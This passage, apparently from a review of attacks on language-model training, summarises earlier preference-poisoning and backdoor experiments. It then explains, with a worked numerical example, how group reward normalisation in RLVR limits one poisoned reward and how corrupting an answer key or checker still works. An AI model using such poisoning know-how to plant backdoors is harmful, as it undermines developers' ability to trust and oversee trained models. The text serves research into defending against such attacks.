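The bounds above apply to simplified learners, but Nika and colleagues list several earlier attacks on actual language models. In 2023, Wang and colleagues changed preference labels without altering the responses. In the same year, Shi and colleagues used trigger words in training prompts to influence a model's judgement of sentiment, and Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor that works across many prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues added new preference pairs in 2024. These experiments show that poisoned preferences can change a language model's behaviour, but neither they nor the theoretical bounds yet establish the smallest number of false comparisons needed to do so in a full-sized model.

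Some language models now learn from rewards that a program computes, for instance by checking the answer to a math problem or running code against tests. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) examines backdoors in this training, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the common method it describes, the model writes several answers to the same question. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

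This scaling limits the effect of one extreme reward. Suppose a model writes eight answers, four right and four wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. After scaling, they count as +1 and −1. If an attacker changes the reward for one wrong answer to 1, that answer counts as about +0.8. A reward of 100 would make it count as about +2.6, and a million would add almost nothing. But with a reward of 100, the four right answers count as about −0.4 each, so training discourages them too. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 prevents one extreme reward from turning the right answers negative, although the attacker can still make a wrong answer look right by corrupting the answer key or the checking program.
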